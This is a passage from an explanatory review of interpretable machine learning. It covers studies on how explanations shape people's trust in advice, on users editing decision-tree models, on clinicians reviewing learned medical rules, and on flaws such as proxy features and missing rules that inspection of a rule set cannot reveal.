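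Van der Waa's team concluded that explanations seem to persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure counted all the advice that people followed, however, so this conclusion needs another step. Let p be the share of advice that is right, F the share of all advice that a person follows, and T the share of the person's decisions that are correct. With only two possible doses, the share of wrong advice that the person follows is

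w = ½ + (F − T) / (2 × (1 − p)).

With p = 2/3, an explanation that raises F by 10 percentage points without changing T raises w by 15 points. If T also rises by 10 points, w doesn't change, and all the additional trust is warranted. In the experiment, correct decisions rose slightly in both explanation groups, but groups of 15 are too small to distinguish a small improvement from none. The explanations therefore probably led people to follow more wrong advice.

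The evidence is also weaker for rules than for examples. The difference between the rule group and the group without explanations only just reached significance (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one person in the rule group who followed the advice a third of the time. For examples, p was below 0.001.

Participants' opinions of the system did not reliably reflect its quality. On average, they estimated its accuracy at 75% in both experiments, although it was always right in the first, where they got no feedback, and right 67% of the time in the second. Their ratings of how well they could tell right advice from wrong also did not correlate with their correct decisions.

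The length of an explanation may also affect how much people rely on a system. Van der Waa and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which explanations with too many factors made people rely too much on the system, and explanations with too few made them rely too much on themselves.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also trust a correct explanation too much by drawing conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little about machine learning. A decision tree or a logistic regression predicted whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, and participants saw four explanations of it:

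| Format | What it showed | A conclusion it did not support | Correct answers about what it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall | Whether a feature raised or lowered the risk | 68% |
| Decision surface | A chart of how one person's prediction changed with two features | Those two features mattered most | 85% |
| Counterfactual | A sentence with feature values that would have given a low-risk prediction | The features in the sentence mattered most | 53% |
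| The model itself | The tree diagram, or the equation with its weights | The feature at the top of the tree mattered most | 50% |

For each format, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. They recognized missing information most often with counterfactuals, though still only 39% of the time.

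Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their results only partly support this. Counterfactuals fit the claim, since they were hard to understand and led to the fewest unsupported conclusions. However, the model itself was just as hard to understand, and people did not misread it significantly less often than the two charts that were easy to understand.

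Among people shown feature importance or the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognized that the information was missing. The difference was not significant for the other two formats. People who scored well on questions about what an explanation did show were no better at recognizing what was missing.

The study did not test a rule set or a rule list. The tree diagram comes closest, and people drew unsupported conclusions more often from explanations of the tree than from explanations of the logistic regression. A printed rule can lead to similar mistakes. Someone refused under R2, which requires high debt and a short time in the job, might conclude that debt matters most to the bank because the rule lists it first, or that applicants with a debt of 44% are much safer than those with 45%. R2 supports neither conclusion.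 A designer could print a note next to the rule saying what it leaves out. Xuan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

### Letting users rewrite the rules

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built CoExplain, a system that lets people who disagree with a neural network change it by editing a decision tree. CoExplain fits the tree to the network and shows it to the user, who can add or remove tests, choose other features, change thresholds and rearrange branches. It then converts the edited tree into a neural network that makes the same decisions, so the edits change the model as well as its explanation.

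Users can also ask the system to improve their tree, either by adjusting only the thresholds or by reorganizing the whole tree. They can lock a threshold, limit how much the new tree differs from theirs, and accept only some of the changes.

The researchers tested CoExplain with 43 university students and other young adults, using data on incomes, house prices and heart disease. They split each dataset into two parts that followed different patterns and trained the original model on one part. Participants received a guideline, a small decision tree learned from the other part, so they started with knowledge that conflicted with the model. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit its rules by hand, and a third could edit them with CoExplain's help.

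| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs predicted correctly, incomes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Model outputs predicted correctly, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model outputs predicted correctly, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
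| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

(The predictions in the table are those that participants made with the tree in view.)

People who could edit the rules predicted the model's outputs much better than people who could only read them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, because people remember what they produce better than what they only read. But each editor predicted a model they had helped write, while the readers predicted one that contradicted the guideline they had just seen. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of already agreeing with the model.

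Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by 19 percentage points, and CoExplain's help recovered about half of that loss. Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data rose, although the overall difference among the groups was not statistically significant. The edits would therefore help a hospital whose patients resemble the guideline data and hurt one whose patients resemble the original data. The researchers gave participants the guideline, so the experiment shows that people can put knowledge into a model, but it did not test whether their own knowledge is correct.

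In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. They also struggled to choose thresholds. CoExplain helps with thresholds, but its suggestions can lead people to trust it too much. Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, and one said they hadn't insisted on their own tree because they expected the AI to produce a better one. The study doesn't show how many of the accepted edits were good.

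### Clinicians' reviews of learned rules

Experts who review rules in their own field know more about the subject than these students did. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), 15 hospital clinicians reviewed 126 rules for predicting deaths in intensive care. RuleFit, a method that adds up the effects of many rules, produced them from the records of 24,508 patients at a Boston hospital.

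For each rule, the clinicians saw the typical values and ranges of its features among the patients it covered, next to the values for all patients. They rated whether the covered patients were more or less likely to die than patients in general, without seeing how many had actually died. The researchers did not ask them to approve or delete rules. The whole review took 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by the actual death rates, and compared the two rankings.

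The clinicians mostly agreed with the data, and some of the largest disagreements seem to have come from their mistakes. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients otherwise in fairly good condition, and they underestimated the danger of high levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood. An expert's objection to a rule is therefore a reason to investigate it but doesn't prove that the rule is wrong.

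The researchers next removed the most disputed rules in stages and retrained the model. Accuracy fell on patients from the same data, but rose on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on patients treated in later years. When only the 53 least disputed rules remained, however, accuracy fell on the recoded and later data too. With fewer disputed rules, the model needed about 400 training patients to reach its best accuracy on the recoded data, compared with about 800 with the full rule set.

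A model that relies on a misleading pattern in its training data does better on test data with the same pattern but worse when the pattern changes. A hospital that tests a model only on its own past records could therefore conclude that the experts' review made the model worse. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using separate data, ideally from another institution, to decide how many disputed rules to remove.

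Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, used the same method to predict when a child in intensive care could safely come off a breathing tube. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists reviewed 46 rules in about 20 minutes. The researchers measured disagreement about each rule as

|rank from the data − rank from the clinicians| / standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings.

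Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to objections the clinicians agreed on. The researchers either removed the most disputed rules or reduced their influence.

The rule with the highest disagreement score covered children who had been on the tube for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. No such child in the training data had come off the tube successfully 12 hours later, so the rule ranked 1st of 46 in the data, the least hopeful position. The clinicians ranked it 43rd, close to the most hopeful. The difference of 42 ranks, divided by a standard deviation of 0.65, gave a score of about 65, while the next highest was 38. The clinicians were closer to the truth, since the success rate for such children was 20% among later patients in the same unit and 40% in another hospital.

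The effect on the whole model was small. In the original unit, AUC was 0.817 before the review and 0.814 after it, which is not a significant difference. In the other hospital, it rose from 0.791 to 0.799. These figures are for the best of several versions, which may make the review look slightly more useful than it was. Still, Gennatas and colleagues found the same pattern of no gain on familiar data and some gain elsewhere.

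*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning system for sudden failures of circulation or breathing. The researchers extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and used a statistical selection method to cut them to 389. Clinicians scored these rules, and after the researchers selected among them and retrained the model, 180 remained. The F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed events, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on patients from the same hospital. Because review and retraining happened together, the clinicians' judgment may account for only part of the improvement.

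The 180 rules averaged nearly nine conditions each, too many to read during an emergency. The bedside display therefore groups the rules into nine patterns, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, and the full rule is available in a separate panel.

Doctors can also choose which inputs the algorithm may use. In *Learning Cognitive-Test-Based Interpretable Rules for Prediction and Early Diagnosis of Dementia* (2022), they selected the cognitive tests the algorithm learned its rules from, then picked the final rules by weighing accuracy against readability. The rules had an AUC of 0.904 for predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would get worse.

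In these reviews, people mostly accepted, rejected or down-weighted rules rather than rewriting them, which may be a sensible division of labor. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* argues that people are often poor at formulating precise rules but good at spotting learned conditions that won't hold for other patients. Its program suggests rules based on past emergencies, and a medical expert uses them as ideas for designing the system. CoExplain's users struggled with thresholds, which supports the first point, and the rule about children on breathing tubes supports the second. However, all the expert reviewers worked in medicine, and fraud analysts or caseworkers might find different faults.

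### What inspection cannot reveal

A reader can see which features a rule uses, but not what those features stand in for. Several of the 126 intensive care rules used an oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a good sign, yet patients covered by some high-ratio rules died more often than clinicians expected.

The explanation was that the researchers had filled in each missing ratio with the average, 332.6. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, almost none of whom were on a breathing tube. A rule that required a ratio above about 337 therefore left out all these patients, and many of those it covered were on a breathing tube. Among patients above that threshold, 13% of those on a tube died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The ratio was partly a proxy for being on a tube, which was not among the model's features.

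The wording of such a rule doesn't reveal this. The clinicians' blind ratings pointed to a problem, but the researchers needed additional records to identify it. Agreement between a model and clinicians can also hide the fact that a feature is a proxy for something else. The oxygen ratio was the most important feature both in a random forest trained on the data and in the clinicians' ratings, but for different reasons. If patients with a breathing tube had died less often than the others, the ratio would have seemed to work as the clinicians expected, and the researchers might not have investigated.

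A designer who suspects that a model's features stand in for a hidden one can test whether they predict it. Gennatas and colleagues used a model's features to predict whether patients had a breathing tube, and were right 97% of the time. A bank could test whether time in the job stands in for age in the same way.

Inspection can't show whether the recorded values are correct either. The same intensive care data included a score for how responsive a patient is. Staff could not assess patients on a breathing tube, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for these patients, which normally indicates a gravely ill patient. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those not on a tube died, compared with 19% of those on one. A rule that uses this score therefore mixes two different groups, even though it looks medically sound. According to Gennatas and colleagues, researchers had largely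 ignored the problem, although the database had more than ten thousand citations.

The outcomes may be mislabeled too. In the warning system, patients counted as having had no event if doctors treated them early enough to prevent a collapse. A rule that correctly flagged such a patient would then look like a false alarm, and an algorithm or a reviewer might remove it. The asthma rule discussed earlier arose similarly, because effective treatment had changed the recorded outcomes.

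A missing rule is the hardest flaw to notice in a rule set. When Wang and colleagues tested the 180 rules on patients from another hospital, the system caught 1,045 of 2,529 events and missed the other 1,484. More than 70% of its alerts were right, so a clinician who checked only the alerts would have had a good impression of it. The random forest also missed many events, catching between 281 and 1,109 depending on its threshold, so this weakness is not unique to rules. But readers of a long, detailed rule set may easily assume that it covers every important case.

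Reading the rules more carefully would not have revealed how many events they missed, so reviewers also need to see cases, including a sample of those that no rule covered. In the loan model, these are the applicants whom the default sends to a loan officer. If officers approve nearly all of those with low debt and no missed payments, the bank has found a rule that is missing from its model.
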